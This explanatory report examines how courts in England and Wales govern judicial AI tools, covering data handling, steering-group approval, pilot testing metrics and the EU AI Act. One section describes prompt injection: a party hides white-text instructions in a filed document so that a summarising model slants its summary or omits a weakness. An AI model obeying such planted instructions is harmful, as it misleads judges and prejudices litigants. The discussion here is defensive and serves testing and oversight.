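A tool without web access can still draw on its own collection of legal texts through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds relevant passages in the collection, then adds them to the prompt so that the model can base its answer on them. Eight of the 45 tools in Sargeant's survey worked this way. Sargeant writes that the method can reduce hallucination but never eliminate it.

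Disabling web access does not by itself prevent hallucination. A model can invent a case without searching, and a search might have shown that the case did not exist.

### Hidden text in a filed document

Most of the text judges would give these tools comes from the parties, and none of the three conditions requires the tool to screen it. The white text that the guidance warns about can reach the model because software that extracts text from a file usually ignores colour. The model then receives the judge's request and the whole document, including the hidden words, as one sequence of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell the judge's instructions from those a party has planted. A planted instruction might make the summary favour one side or leave out a weakness in that side's case.

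Data residency and enterprise data protection do not guard against hidden instructions in a file, because they protect the file without removing any of its text. If web access is disabled, the hidden instructions cannot make the tool fetch more instructions from a website or send out case material in a search, but they can still distort the summary.

The rule that judges must read the underlying documents gives only indirect protection against white text, which software can read but a person cannot see. A judge who reads the page will not see the hidden text, but may notice, for example, that the summary omits a damaging admission on page 12. Software could do better by comparing the text in the file with what appears on the page and flagging any difference. Press reports of the position statement do not mention such a check among the features a tool must have. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary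 treats white text as a further reason for judges to take personal responsibility for whatever they issue in their name.

### Rules for judges and their staff

In its guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges who use a public chatbot instead of an approved tool to enter only information that is already public, and to regard anything they type "as being published to all the world". They should assume that they are disclosing the information even with the chat history off, although the provider should then delete conversations after 30 days. If a chatbot app on a phone asks for access to other information on the device, judges should refuse.

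Judges should use work devices for AI. They should also discuss with clerks, assistants and other staff how those staff use it. Staff who use AI on a laptop from HMCTS or the ministry also need the approval of an HMCTS service manager.

The Upper Tribunal has been equally strict with lawyers. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided in November 2025, it ruled that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. This description of the technology is too strong, because ChatGPT is not open source and a document uploaded to it does not normally appear on a public web page. Birss, who quoted the decision in his Courts and Tribunals Judiciary speech, allowed that there might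 be "more to be said" about the facts, but thought that users could not assume their information stayed confidential.

A tool's brand is a poor guide to whether it is safe, because two products with the same name can handle a document differently depending on the contract and the settings. The Ministry of Justice has piloted a business version of ChatGPT on what it calls a secure platform, while the tribunal was concerned with the public version.

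A judge who accidentally discloses private or confidential information should contact their leadership judge and the Judicial Office. If the disclosure includes personal data, it also counts as a data incident, which the judge should report to the Judicial Office on a special form. For example, a judge who pasted a claimant's medical report into a public chatbot would have to report it even if nobody else seemed to have seen it. The same procedure applies to suspected security breaches, so it would also cover one involving Copilot. The guidance sets no deadline for reporting.

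The New York state courts also restrict judges to approved tools, which the courts' technology division chooses. Their interim policy of October 2025 covers all judges and staff, and applies to court work on any device (New York State Unified Court System, 2025). CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* explains that nobody may enter case numbers, party names or court documents into an AI system that the courts do not control. This rule is stricter than the English guidance, which lets judges put information that is already public into a public chatbot. New York's rule covers even public records, because a court may later seal the case. The policy also limits staff to "private models", which The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* describes as models under the court system's control that share no data with public tools. The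 court did not immediately answer a question about how it would monitor compliance.

### One judgment, from upload to deletion

A family case reported by the Law Gazette shows how a judge might use such a system with a confidential document. Her Honour Judge Hesford had to establish how a baby suffered a skull fracture at eight months old. Both parents had learning and cognitive difficulties. With all the parties' agreement, the judge put her full judgment through the judiciary's secure application, which is based on Copilot, to produce a simplified summary and a bullet-point version. The Law Gazette does not describe how the system handled the file. Microsoft's general documentation covers much of this, although the judiciary may have chosen different settings.

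When a user attaches a document, Copilot Chat saves a copy in a special folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, according to the blog post *Documents uploaded through Copilot Chat are not used to train AI models* (2025). A judge who signs in to eJudiciary and attaches a judgment may therefore create a second copy without knowing it. The judiciary's guidance does not explain whether eJudiciary works this way.

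**Processing.** The system sends the text and the judge's instruction to the model inside Microsoft's service boundary. A tool that meets the October 2026 conditions sends nothing to Bing. The guidance does not identify the model or the country where it runs.

**Output.** The answer appears in the chat, and the judge checks it and copies it into a document. Judge Hesford attached both versions to the full judgment, where anyone can compare them. The advocates all found them "immensely useful". The Law Gazette does not report whether she had to correct anything.

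**Logging.** Microsoft records the user's instruction and the tool's answer. The customer's administrators can search these records, but neither the guidance nor the ministers' answers identify who can do so for judges' accounts. Whether those administrators are civil servants in the ministry would matter a good deal in a tax or asylum case, where the government is a party.

**Deletion.** Microsoft says users can delete their Copilot history, but the organisation sets its own retention rules, which may keep a copy for longer. Deleting the conversation may also leave the file in OneDrive. The guidance gives no retention period for the history or the file, so a judge who relied on it alone could not tell when the last copy of the judgment would be deleted.

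## Who approves a tool and who supervises its use

A tool that meets all three technical conditions still needs approval from the central steering group, which Birss chairs as lead judge for AI. According to Scottish Legal News, the group oversees the development, testing and deployment of AI tools. It must assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can proceed. It also provides a route for escalating concerns.

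The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says the policy covers tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary", so it presumably includes those a judicial assistant uses to summarise papers for a judge.

### The route to approval

The table sets out each step as the two press reports describe it.

| Step | What the reports establish | What neither report covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | New products and new uses both need an assessment | Who may propose one, and with what evidence |
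| Membership | The lead judge for AI is the chair | Who the other members are |
| Assessment | The group looks at five kinds of issue | The criteria for passing |
| Decision | Nothing new proceeds before the assessment | Whether the group itself grants approval, gives reasons or publishes minutes |
| Escalation | The group provides a route for concerns | Who may use it, and what happens next |
| Review | The judiciary keeps its approach under review | Any timetable, or a duty to reassess approved tools |
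| Withdrawal | Nothing | Whether the group can suspend or withdraw a tool |

A proposal can start with an announcement by ministers, as with the AI assistants planned for the Crown Court. Others could presumably come from a judge who wants help with chronologies, from HMCTS or from a software company.

The five kinds of issue leave the group a lot of discretion. For the assistants' legal research, a legal issue would be whether a judge may rely on a case the tool found without first inviting both sides to comment on it. An ethical issue would be whether the tool works less well for some defendants, such as those who gave police interviews through an interpreter. The operational assessment might cover what a court does when the system fails during a trial. Security would include hidden text that a party can plant in a document, and data protection would include who can read the logs.

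The list does not include accuracy, although the pilots measure it and the group presumably considers the results. Somebody then has to decide how accurate a tool must be. If a pilot found a serious error in two out of a hundred summaries, one member might accept that rate because a judge will check every summary, while another might think it far too high for criminal cases.

It is also unclear whether "proceed" means proceed to a pilot or to general use. If the group must assess a tool before its pilot, it has to decide with little evidence of how the tool performs. If it assesses the tool only before general use, the pilot may already have involved real people's cases. The group could assess each tool twice, which would fit its responsibility for both testing and deployment, but neither report describes two stages.

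Approving each new use is practical for a transcription program, which does one job, but much harder for Copilot, because a judge can type in any request. A judge who normally uses it for summaries might ask it which of two witnesses gave the more consistent account. That is arguably a new use, and the steering group would probably never hear of it.

Copilot also reached judges eighteen months before the position statement. In a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to HMCTS, criticised how this happened. She found that family judges' uses of Copilot had emerged "piecemeal through guidance, policy documents and judicial speeches" and not through a published process (Hilborne, 2026, *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*). The position statement partly answers this criticism by giving one body responsibility for new uses,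 but neither press report states whether that body has assessed the uses judges had already adopted.

Byrom also pointed out that Microsoft advises against using Copilot "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights". Nearly everything a family judge decides affects somebody's rights. The judiciary could reply that the judge's decision, rather than Copilot's summary, affects those rights. This is a reasonable reading of the advice if Microsoft is mainly worried about automated decisions, but a weaker one where the judge relies heavily on the summary. A legal assessment of Copilot should address whether the advice covers such summaries.

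### Who sits on the steering group

Other judicial bodies concerned with AI have been more open about their membership. Birss chairs a working group on lawyers' use of AI for the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts. The Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* names all of the group's eight members, who include a lay representative and people from the Bar Council and the Law Society. The group published an interim report in February 2026.

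Lord Burnett, an earlier Lord Chief Justice, set up an advisory group on AI under Richard Susskind, a writer on legal technology. Local Government Lawyer's *Lord Chief Justice sets up advisory group for judiciary on Artificial Intelligence* lists senior judges among the group's members and describes its remit, which included the training of judges and the legal and ethical effects of AI. There is more reason to know who belongs to the steering group, because it controls whether a product can go ahead, while the advisory group only gave advice.

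If officials from HMCTS or the ministry sit on the group, they help to assess products that their own colleagues built or bought, but without them the judges may lack people who understand the software. Outside technologists with no ties to the suppliers would help with both problems.

The group also helps to develop the tools, and people who have spent a year shaping a product may be reluctant to reject it. Birss uses Copilot enthusiastically and has praised the transcription tool. This gives him practical knowledge that a sceptic might lack, but it makes it more important that someone in the group is willing to argue against the tools.

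### After approval

If a judge notices that a summarising tool has merged two brothers with the same surname into one person, the judge can correct that summary, but the tool may make the same mistake for other judges. The guidance's procedure for reporting accidental disclosures would not apply, because no information has leaked, so the judge would need to use the steering group's escalation route.

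A route for reporting errors works best if someone collects and counts the reports. If the tool confuses two brothers once, that looks like an isolated mistake, but thirty such errors in a month would be a reason to stop using it in family cases. The press accounts do not mention a central record of errors.

The judiciary has promised to review its approach, but that is not a promise to recheck individual products. A supplier can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name or appearance. If the steering group does not treat the updated assistant as a new product, judges could be using a model that nobody has tested for their work.

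The group would also need a way to withdraw a tool that went wrong. It could presumably ask whoever administers the system to switch the tool off, but this becomes harder as the courts depend more on it. For example, if a court had ended its contract with human transcribers, withdrawing the AI transcription tool might leave the court without a usable written record of its hearings.

### The government's own process

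Tools from HMCTS or the Ministry of Justice also come under the government's plans for AI. In July 2025 the ministry published its *AI Action Plan for Justice*, a three-year strategy for using AI in the ministry and the wider justice system. According to Sargeant, it also set up the Justice AI Unit to oversee the plan and promised its staff secure AI assistants. At a Microsoft event in February 2026, David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor and Deputy Prime Minister, announced more use of AI in the courts. He mentioned transcription, summarising judgments and scheduling cases, and described the ministry as one of the fastest-growing users of Copilot in government.

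HMCTS has its own rules, the Responsible AI Principles. Levitt told Parliament in December 2025 that they cover the development, delivery and maintenance of AI systems, and are meant to keep AI in the courts "appropriate, safe and controlled". In a one-page summary of its AI plans from April 2026, HMCTS (2026) explained the three words:

- **Appropriate** means lawful, fair and proportionate.
- **Safe** means reliable, secure and explainable.
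- **Controlled** means transparent and accountable.

HMCTS also set four priorities: using AI where it solves a real problem, starting small and expanding after testing, supporting its staff, and putting safety, fairness and governance first. It was exploring transcription, case summaries, anonymisation and AI search. The first three closely match uses the judiciary has piloted.

These principles only partly overlap with the steering group's five kinds of issue. HMCTS explicitly requires tools to be reliable and explainable. Explainability is a hard standard for a large language model to meet, especially a proprietary one, so HMCTS may mean something more modest, such as being able to explain what a tool is for and how staff check it.

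The two processes probably connect when officials bring the judges a tool they have developed, but the one-page summary does not describe this step. By then, money and reputations may be at stake. For example, if the steering group refused the Crown Court assistants, it would be rejecting something the Deputy Prime Minister had already promised in public.

Some tools may never reach the steering group. A program that helps court staff sort incoming forms is probably a matter for HMCTS alone. But if the same program also suggests which cases should come to court first, it affects listing, which is a judicial responsibility that staff carry out under judges' direction. Someone therefore has to notice when an administrative tool starts to affect judicial responsibilities.

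### When the government is a party

Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber use a transcription tool that the judiciary, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice explored together. The Home Office is the other party in almost every case there, so one part of the government helps supply the record of evidence that people give against another. The Ministry of Justice is also often a party to court cases, for example when prisoners sue over their treatment or people challenge a refusal of legal aid.

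A developer might, for example, instruct a summarising tool to concentrate on the issues in the Home Office's refusal letter, because the dispute usually lies there. Every summary would then start from the government's view of the case. Everyone who worked on the tool could consider the instruction sensible, and an asylum seeker's lawyer could not object to it without knowing it existed.

The ministry's priorities could also influence which tools exist. The ministry is under pressure to reduce backlogs, so it has good reason to pay for software that saves time. A tool that searched for evidence the judge had overlooked might improve decisions but lengthen cases, so it would be harder to justify in a budget.

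The judiciary says that judges control which tools are approved, and this is a substantial safeguard. Ministers cannot require a judge to use a tool the judiciary has not approved. A steering group examined the instructions given to the summariser and could have them changed. Judges also read the original papers and can ignore what the software produces.

The safeguard's value depends on what the group can find out for itself. If it relies on the ministry's engineers to explain how a tool works, it may not know which questions to ask. Legal Futures' *Senior judiciary “inadequately resourced to deliver leadership”* describes another report by Byrom, for the Nuffield Foundation, which found that senior judges lacked the resources and support for their leadership duties. Approving AI tools adds a technical job to those duties. A veto also does not give judges the money for an alternative.

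Buying from a private company does not remove the problem, because the supplier gains more control and officials may still choose the tool's settings. In the report that Hilborne covered, Byrom argued that the government and HMCTS were handing digital justice services to private providers through "delegation by default". Earlier reforms had favoured technology that the public sector built and owned. Byrom blamed the change on tight budgets, the disappointing results of the £1 billion court reform programme and the speed of progress in generative AI. The state can inspect and change a publicly built tool more easily, but building it publicly gives more control to an institution that is often a party to court cases.

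Scotland has a different arrangement. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service is not part of a ministry, and the Lord President, Scotland's most senior judge, chairs its board. A similar body in England and Wales would put judges in charge of developing tools as well as approving them. The government would still fund it, and it might still buy the same software from Microsoft.

In law, the appearance of bias matters as well as actual influence. Since *Porter v Magill* (2001), the test for apparent bias has been whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. A court would be unlikely to find such a possibility merely because the ministry supplied a judge's software, but evidence that the software favoured the government's case would make that finding more likely. The judiciary could reassure such an observer more easily if it published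 the steering group's membership and its reasons for approving each tool.

### Who supervises the use of personal data

The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, can investigate and fine a ministry that mishandles personal information. But section 117 of the Data Protection Act 2018 bars the Commissioner from supervising courts, tribunals and individuals when they act in a judicial capacity. This protects judicial independence, because a regulator who could demand a judge's working notes, or fine a court for how it used a witness's medical records, might influence the outcome of a case.

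Courts must still comply with the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which requires them to keep personal data secure, assess high-risk processing in advance and have a proper contract with any company that processes data for them. But paragraph 14 of Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts judicial work from most of the rights people have over their data, including the rights to receive a copy of it, to have it corrected or erased and to object to its use. A party therefore cannot use a data protection request to make a judge hand over the prompts behind a judgment.

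The 2018 Act does not define "judicial capacity". The Court of Justice of the European Union read the same phrase broadly in *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), holding that it covered a Dutch court's decision to let journalists see case documents. British courts do not have to follow that judgment, which came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

A judge who uses Copilot to summarise a witness statement is clearly acting in a judicial capacity. A leadership judge who uses it to find emails about a colleague's sick leave is probably not, so the Commissioner could investigate a complaint about that use. The ministry is probably not acting in a judicial capacity either when it buys software, decides how long to keep logs or gives administrators access to them. The Commissioner could therefore examine the ministry's contracts and security, but not how a judge had used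 the tool in a particular case.

Within that protected area, the judiciary supervises itself. It has its own privacy notice, and a Judicial Data Protection Panel considers complaints about how judges and courts handle personal data in their judicial work. No statute gives the panel the Commissioner's powers to demand documents or impose fines. Self-supervision preserves independence from the government, but it means the judiciary approves the tools, uses them and deals with the complaints.

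### The law on automated decisions

Data protection law has separate rules for decisions that a machine makes on its own. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to prohibit most such decisions if they had legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision, lets them comment on and contest it, and provides human intervention.

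Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin or religion. Unless the person gives explicit consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and there must be a substantial public interest in using the information. Many family and asylum cases depend on such information. The 2025 Act made similar changes to the separate rules for law enforcement.

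All these rules apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A judge who reads the papers, corrects an AI summary and writes a reasoned judgment is plainly involved, so the rules do not restrict the uses the judiciary has piloted. Vos's judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to approve is a harder case. If the judge spent a minute on each, the approval might not count as meaningful involvement, and the court would then have to provide the safeguards. The exemption for judicial work does not remove this duty, but the Commissioner could not enforce it.

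Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore influence how much a judge must do before a decision legally counts as human. The position statement forbids AI from determining the outcome even where data protection law, including those regulations, would allow it.

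## How a tool is tested before judges rely on it

The judiciary tests AI tools through pilots. According to the position statement, as quoted by Rose, the pilots examined how reliable the outputs are, how much human checking they need, how to handle sensitive material, and what safeguards a tool needs before judges use it in live work. Scottish Legal News reported that the pilots began with lower-risk uses in controlled settings.

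The quoted passage describes what earlier pilots examined and says that the lessons "have shaped this statement". It does not require every new tool to be piloted on the same four questions. The steering group's assessment comes closest to such a requirement, so what counts as "robust testing" depends largely on what that group chooses to ask for.

Neither press report mentions a pass mark, a standard set of test documents, a tester independent of the developers, publication of the results, or retesting when a supplier updates the model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary website estimates that the statement takes four minutes to read, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure. The steering group may have a detailed procedure in an internal document, but neither report refers to such a document.

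### What a pilot can measure

The safest way to start is with closed cases, because a mistake cannot harm a litigant. Testers run the tool on the files and compare its output with a reference answer that people prepared without seeing that output. The conditions are artificial, because the files are complete and nobody is in a hurry. The testers could then run the tool alongside live hearings while the judge works from ordinary notes. After that, judges could start using the output while a second person checks the same material in full. "Controlled settings" could describe any of these arrangements.

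Reliability takes the most work to measure, and each kind of output needs its own method. The other three questions are more practical.

A pilot can measure how much human checking a tool needs by timing the checks. If a judge would take an hour to write a summary and needs 50 minutes to check the tool's version, the tool saves only 10 minutes. The pilot also has to count the errors that remain after checking, because a quick check may have been careless.

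To check whether sensitive material remains after deletion, testers can put an invented name in a dummy file, delete the file, and later search the logs and backups for the name. They can test the operational safeguards by trying to defeat them, for example by uploading a document with instructions hidden in white text, asking the tool to fetch a web page, or cutting the connection halfway through a hearing to see how much of the record survives.

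Whoever sets the pass mark should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever error rate the tool achieved. A sensible pass mark would also set separate limits for serious and trivial errors, since a court can tolerate many misplaced commas but very few admissions that the tool has made up.

Time savings are easier to measure than errors, and evaluations tend to focus on them. The Justice AI Unit lists three "pilot signals" for its transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, none of which is an error rate: less manual note-taking, faster production of documents, and more time for judges to engage with the parties and the evidence. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports a review which found that organisations across the justice system likewise measure AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people with their legal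 problems. In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, a newspaper column on AI in the courts, the Chinese legal academics Chen and Xu (2026) argue that even accuracy and time saved are not enough. They would also ask whether a tool weakens judges' independent judgement, whether it overlooks what is particular to a case, and whether people can find and correct its errors.

Starting with lower-risk uses limits the damage while judges learn how a tool behaves, but it produces little evidence about riskier uses. A model that summarises emails well may still do badly with a bundle of contradictory witness statements.

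The risk depends on the material as well as the task. Justice Transcribe records judges' oral decisions and witnesses' evidence. A judge who reads a transcript of her own decision will probably notice a wrong word, because she knows what she meant. If the same software mishears an asylum seeker's account of an arrest, the mistake may end up in the reasons for disbelieving him. Transcription is therefore too broad a category to class as low-risk. The AI assistants planned for the Crown Court are far from low-risk by any standard.

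### Transcription

The standard measure for transcription is the word error rate. A person listens to the recording and writes out exactly what everyone said. Software then lines up this reference transcript with the tool's version and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The formula is:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

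To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people speak 9,000 words in an hour-long hearing. The tool gets 200 words wrong, drops 110 and adds 50. That makes 360 errors, and a word error rate of 4% (360 / 9,000).

According to Digital Watch's *MoJ explores AI for criminal court transcripts*, the contractors who produce Crown Court transcripts must reach 99.5% accuracy, and an AI tool would need to meet a similar threshold. If that means a word error rate of 0.5%, the contractors are allowed up to 45 errors in the 9,000-word hearing. The tool in the illustration made eight times as many. Digital Watch does not explain how the contracts count errors, and a tester who counts every missing "um" will get a much worse figure than one who ignores them.

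The result of a test also depends on which kind of human transcript the tool is compared with. The contractors offer transcripts made from recordings, on-site transcripts that they refine into a final document, and real-time transcripts for immediate use. A live transcript will usually contain more mistakes than one that somebody has corrected against the recording, so a fair test would compare the tool's transcript with a human one produced at the same stage.

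The planned HMCTS study of Justice Transcribe in the Crown Court will examine whether the tool could meet "required accuracy standards". The April 2026 press release announcing the study, *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, does not specify those standards.

The main weakness of the word error rate is that it gives every word equal weight. Suppose the most important answer in a hearing is "I did not see the knife", and the transcript reads "I did see the knife". If the other 8,999 words are correct, the word error rate is about 0.01%, far better than the contractors' target, even though the transcript reverses the witness's answer. A transcript of the same hearing that left out only 90 "ums" would have a higher error rate, 1%, but wouldn't mislead anyone.

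A court needs a separate count of the errors that could change the meaning. Testers could list every negative, name, number and date in the reference transcript and check how many the tool got right. They should also check whether the tool attributes the words to the right speaker, because the usual word error rate doesn't measure this. For example, if a barrister says "you hit him first" to a defendant and he answers "no", a transcript that swaps the speakers would attribute the denial to the barrister, even if every word is correct.

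Justice Transcribe also turns its transcripts into structured case notes. This step needs its own test because even a perfect transcript can produce a poor note. If a transcript omits the word "not", the note will repeat the mistake without the surrounding words that might have alerted the judge.

All of these tests require the original audio. When the government announced the HMCTS study, Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for courts to keep recordings so that people could check transcripts against them. According to the New Law Journal, Dixon also wanted the research to assess accuracy, fairness, confidentiality and staff training needs.

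### Summaries and chronologies

A summary has no single correct version, so testers cannot compare it with a reference word by word. They can instead look for two kinds of failure.

An unsupported statement is a claim in the summary that the documents do not back up. To find unsupported statements, testers split the summary into separate factual claims and look for each one in the documents. The claim "the tenant reported the leak on 12 March" contains at least three things to check: who made the report, what it was about and when it was made. Testers should mark a claim as unsupported if it turns an allegation into a fact, even if the date and names are right.

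An omission is something important in the documents that the summary leaves out. To find omissions, testers read the documents before they see the summary, and list the points a judge would need. They then count how many of those points appear in the summary.

Suppose a witness statement contains 20 important points. The tool's summary contains 25 claims, of which the documents support 24, and it covers 17 of the 20 points. The rate of unsupported claims is 1 in 25, or 4%, and the rate of omissions is 3 in 20, or 15%. Reporting only the first figure from a pilot would make the tool look much better than it is. A developer can also improve one figure while making the other worse. For example, a two-line summary will rarely contain anything false, but it will leave out most of the statement.

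Omissions are harder to measure because people disagree about what is important. One lawyer might list a witness's poor eyesight, while another might think it irrelevant because the meeting took place in daylight. Testers therefore usually have two people list the important points independently, then report how often the two agree. If they agree on only 14 points out of 20, an omission rate of 15% reflects the choice of points as much as the tool's performance.

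Neither count measures what a summary emphasises. Testers could look for the effect of emphasis by giving judges different summaries of the same papers and asking what they think the case is about.

This marking is slow, so developers often use a second AI model to do it. That allows much larger tests, but the second model may miss the same things as the first. Testers would need to compare its marks with those of lawyers on a fairly large sample before trusting the rest of its marks.

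Testers also have to run the tool more than once on the same papers, because its answers vary. Suppose a tool leaves a defendant's alibi out of one in ten summaries of the same papers. A tester who runs it once has a 90% chance of missing the error. After 20 runs, that chance falls to about 12%.

Chronologies are easier to mark because most entries have a date that is either right or wrong. Testers again keep two counts, one of invented or misdated events and one of missing events. If the parties disagree about when a meeting took place, a chronology that gives only one date is wrong, even if that date turns out to be correct.

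### Redaction

Recall and precision measure how well a tool finds the details it should remove. Recall is the share of identifying details that the tool caught, and precision is the share of the tool's markings that were correct.

In this invented example, a family judgment contains 50 details that could identify a child. The tool marks 60 passages. Of these, 48 are identifying details and 12 are harmless.

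- Recall is 48 / 50, or 96%.
- Precision is 48 / 60, or 80%.

Restoring the 12 harmless passages that the tool blacked out takes the judge some time, but if nobody restores them, the public can't read part of the judgment. The two details the tool missed could reveal who the child is. Recall, the share of identifying details the tool catches, therefore matters more than avoiding unnecessary redactions. But recall isn't enough by itself, because a tool that blacked out the entire judgment would score 100%.

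A judgment protects the child only if the tool or the judge catches every identifying detail. If a tool with 96% recall had an independent 96% chance of catching each detail, it would catch all 50 in only about 13% of judgments. The true figure could be quite different because real misses tend to cluster. For example, a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. A pilot should therefore report how many judgments had no missed details, as well as the average recall.

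This calculation does not work for details that identify somebody only in combination. Suppose a judgment mentions a town of 20,000 people, a mother who is a nurse, and twins. The town might have 300 nurses and 150 families with twins, but only two nurses with twins (these figures are also invented). Removing the town, the job or the twins would make the family much harder to find, so there is no single correct list of redactions to compare the tool with. A tester who marked all three as essential would penalise a tool that had sensibly removed only one.

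Testing the finished document makes more sense. Testers can ask someone who does not know the family to identify them from the redacted judgment, using search engines, social media and local newspapers. The Information Commissioner's guidance on anonymisation calls this the "motivated intruder" test. It measures the risk of identification more directly than recall does, though a stranger may fail to identify a family that a neighbour or grandparent would recognise at once.

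### How many trials are enough

A pilot with no errors does not prove that the tool never makes them. A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of summaries has about a 37% chance of producing 100 summaries without one.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as an upper bound. Suppose the true error rate is *p*. The chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 100 trials:

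(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

An error rate of up to about 3% is still compatible with 100 trials without an error. The "rule of three" approximates this upper bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. The last column of the table applies each bound to an imaginary court system that produces 10,000 summaries a year.

| Trials with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 summaries at that rate |
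| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the upper bound from a test. But a steering group that wants to be confident of fewer than one serious error in 1,000 summaries needs roughly 3,000 trials without a serious error, and many more if the tool makes any. If testers found two errors in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2% to 7%. A group that had set its pass mark at 2% could not tell from this result whether the tool had passed.

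The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which judges will use the tool. A hundred summaries drawn from three large cases are not independent, because one badly scanned exhibit may cause the same mistake in dozens of them. Pilots that rely on volunteers may not resemble ordinary use, because the judges who come forward are likely to be comfortable with technology and may try the tool on their more straightforward files.

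### Accents, languages and types of case

An average can hide a group of people for whom the tool works badly. Suppose a transcription tool has a word error rate of 3% for 90% of speakers and 15% for the other 10%. If everyone speaks for the same length of time, the overall rate is 4.2%, which does not show that one speaker in ten gets a transcript with five times as many mistakes.

These mistakes could matter most in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where judges already use the transcription tool. Many witnesses there speak English as a second language or give evidence through an interpreter. Judges often assess an account partly by its consistency, so if the software transcribes "thirteen" as "thirty", a truthful witness can seem to have changed his story. A pilot should therefore report error rates by accent, and separately for evidence given through an interpreter. It should also include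 hearings where the witness and the interpreter talk over each other, since the software may transcribe the foreign words as English ones.

Tools used in Wales need their own tests because the Welsh Language Act 1993 allows anyone taking part in legal proceedings there to speak Welsh. Some witnesses will switch between Welsh and English in the same answer, and a tool that handles each language well may still make mistakes when they switch.

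For summaries, the main differences are in the documents. A commercial dispute may consist of typed contracts and emails, while a family case may include handwritten notes, photographs of text messages and school reports. Documents also differ depending on who wrote them. In the April speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Birss said that courts were seeing more documents that litigants without lawyers had drafted with AI. He said these could be very long and contain mistakes, although litigants often put their case more clearly than before. Developers who had tested a summariser only on lawyers' submissions would not have tested it on documents like these.

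Testers need a separate sample for each kind of case they want to report on. To show that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of summaries in each of ten kinds of case, they would need about 300 trials without a serious error in each, or 3,000 in all. A pilot will rarely be that large, so the steering group has to decide which kinds of case matter most. It could also approve a tool only for the kinds of case in which testers have examined it.

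### Retesting after an update

Test results apply to one version of a tool. Changing the underlying model, the standing instructions or the software that extracts text from files can alter the tool's output.

Software developers check updates through regression testing. They run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of test cases and compare the results case by case, because totals alone can mislead. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 10 of 500 test summaries and the new one in 8. That small improvement could easily be chance. If five of the eight errors are in summaries that the old version got right, the update has also introduced new mistakes, and judges who had learned to watch for the old ones may not look for them.

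Developers should not have access to the test set. If they can see it, they may adjust the tool until it passes without making it better at anything else. Testers also need to add new material from time to time, as the law and the documents change.

Retesting also requires advance notice of updates. A court that buys access to a model running in a supplier's data centre may not control when the supplier replaces it. The contract could require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version running until the tests are complete. This would cost money. A security fix might also be too urgent to wait for the full tests, so the court would also need a short emergency test that it could run in a day.

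### The EU's requirements

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not apply to the courts of England and Wales, but it shows what more specific testing rules could look like. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case.

These duties are not yet in force. They were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act earlier this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems of this kind, as Chen and Xu note. The table compares the Act as passed in 2024 with press reports of the position statement.

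| Matter | EU AI Act | Position statement, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass marks | The provider tests against measures and thresholds that it has defined beforehand (Article 9) | None mentioned |
| Test data | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors (Article 10) | None mentioned |
| Accuracy figures | The provider states them in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15) | None mentioned |
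| Independent tester | Not required for court tools, whose providers assess themselves (Article 43) | None mentioned |
| Updates | A substantial modification requires a new assessment (Article 43) | A general promise to review the approach |

The Act regulates how a tool is tested more strictly than the results it must achieve. It sets no maximum error rate for a court summary. The provider chooses a threshold that suits the tool's purpose, and a provider with a weak product has an incentive to choose a lenient one. But it must choose the threshold before the test and document the result, which makes a lenient threshold easier for a regulator to challenge.

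Many of the uses the English judiciary has piloted might fall outside the strict rules. The Act's introductory recitals exclude purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments. Article 6 also exempts some tools that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, if they do not materially influence the decision. A transcription tool could probably qualify. A summary of the evidence is harder to classify, because it is preparatory in form but can affect how a judge understands the case.

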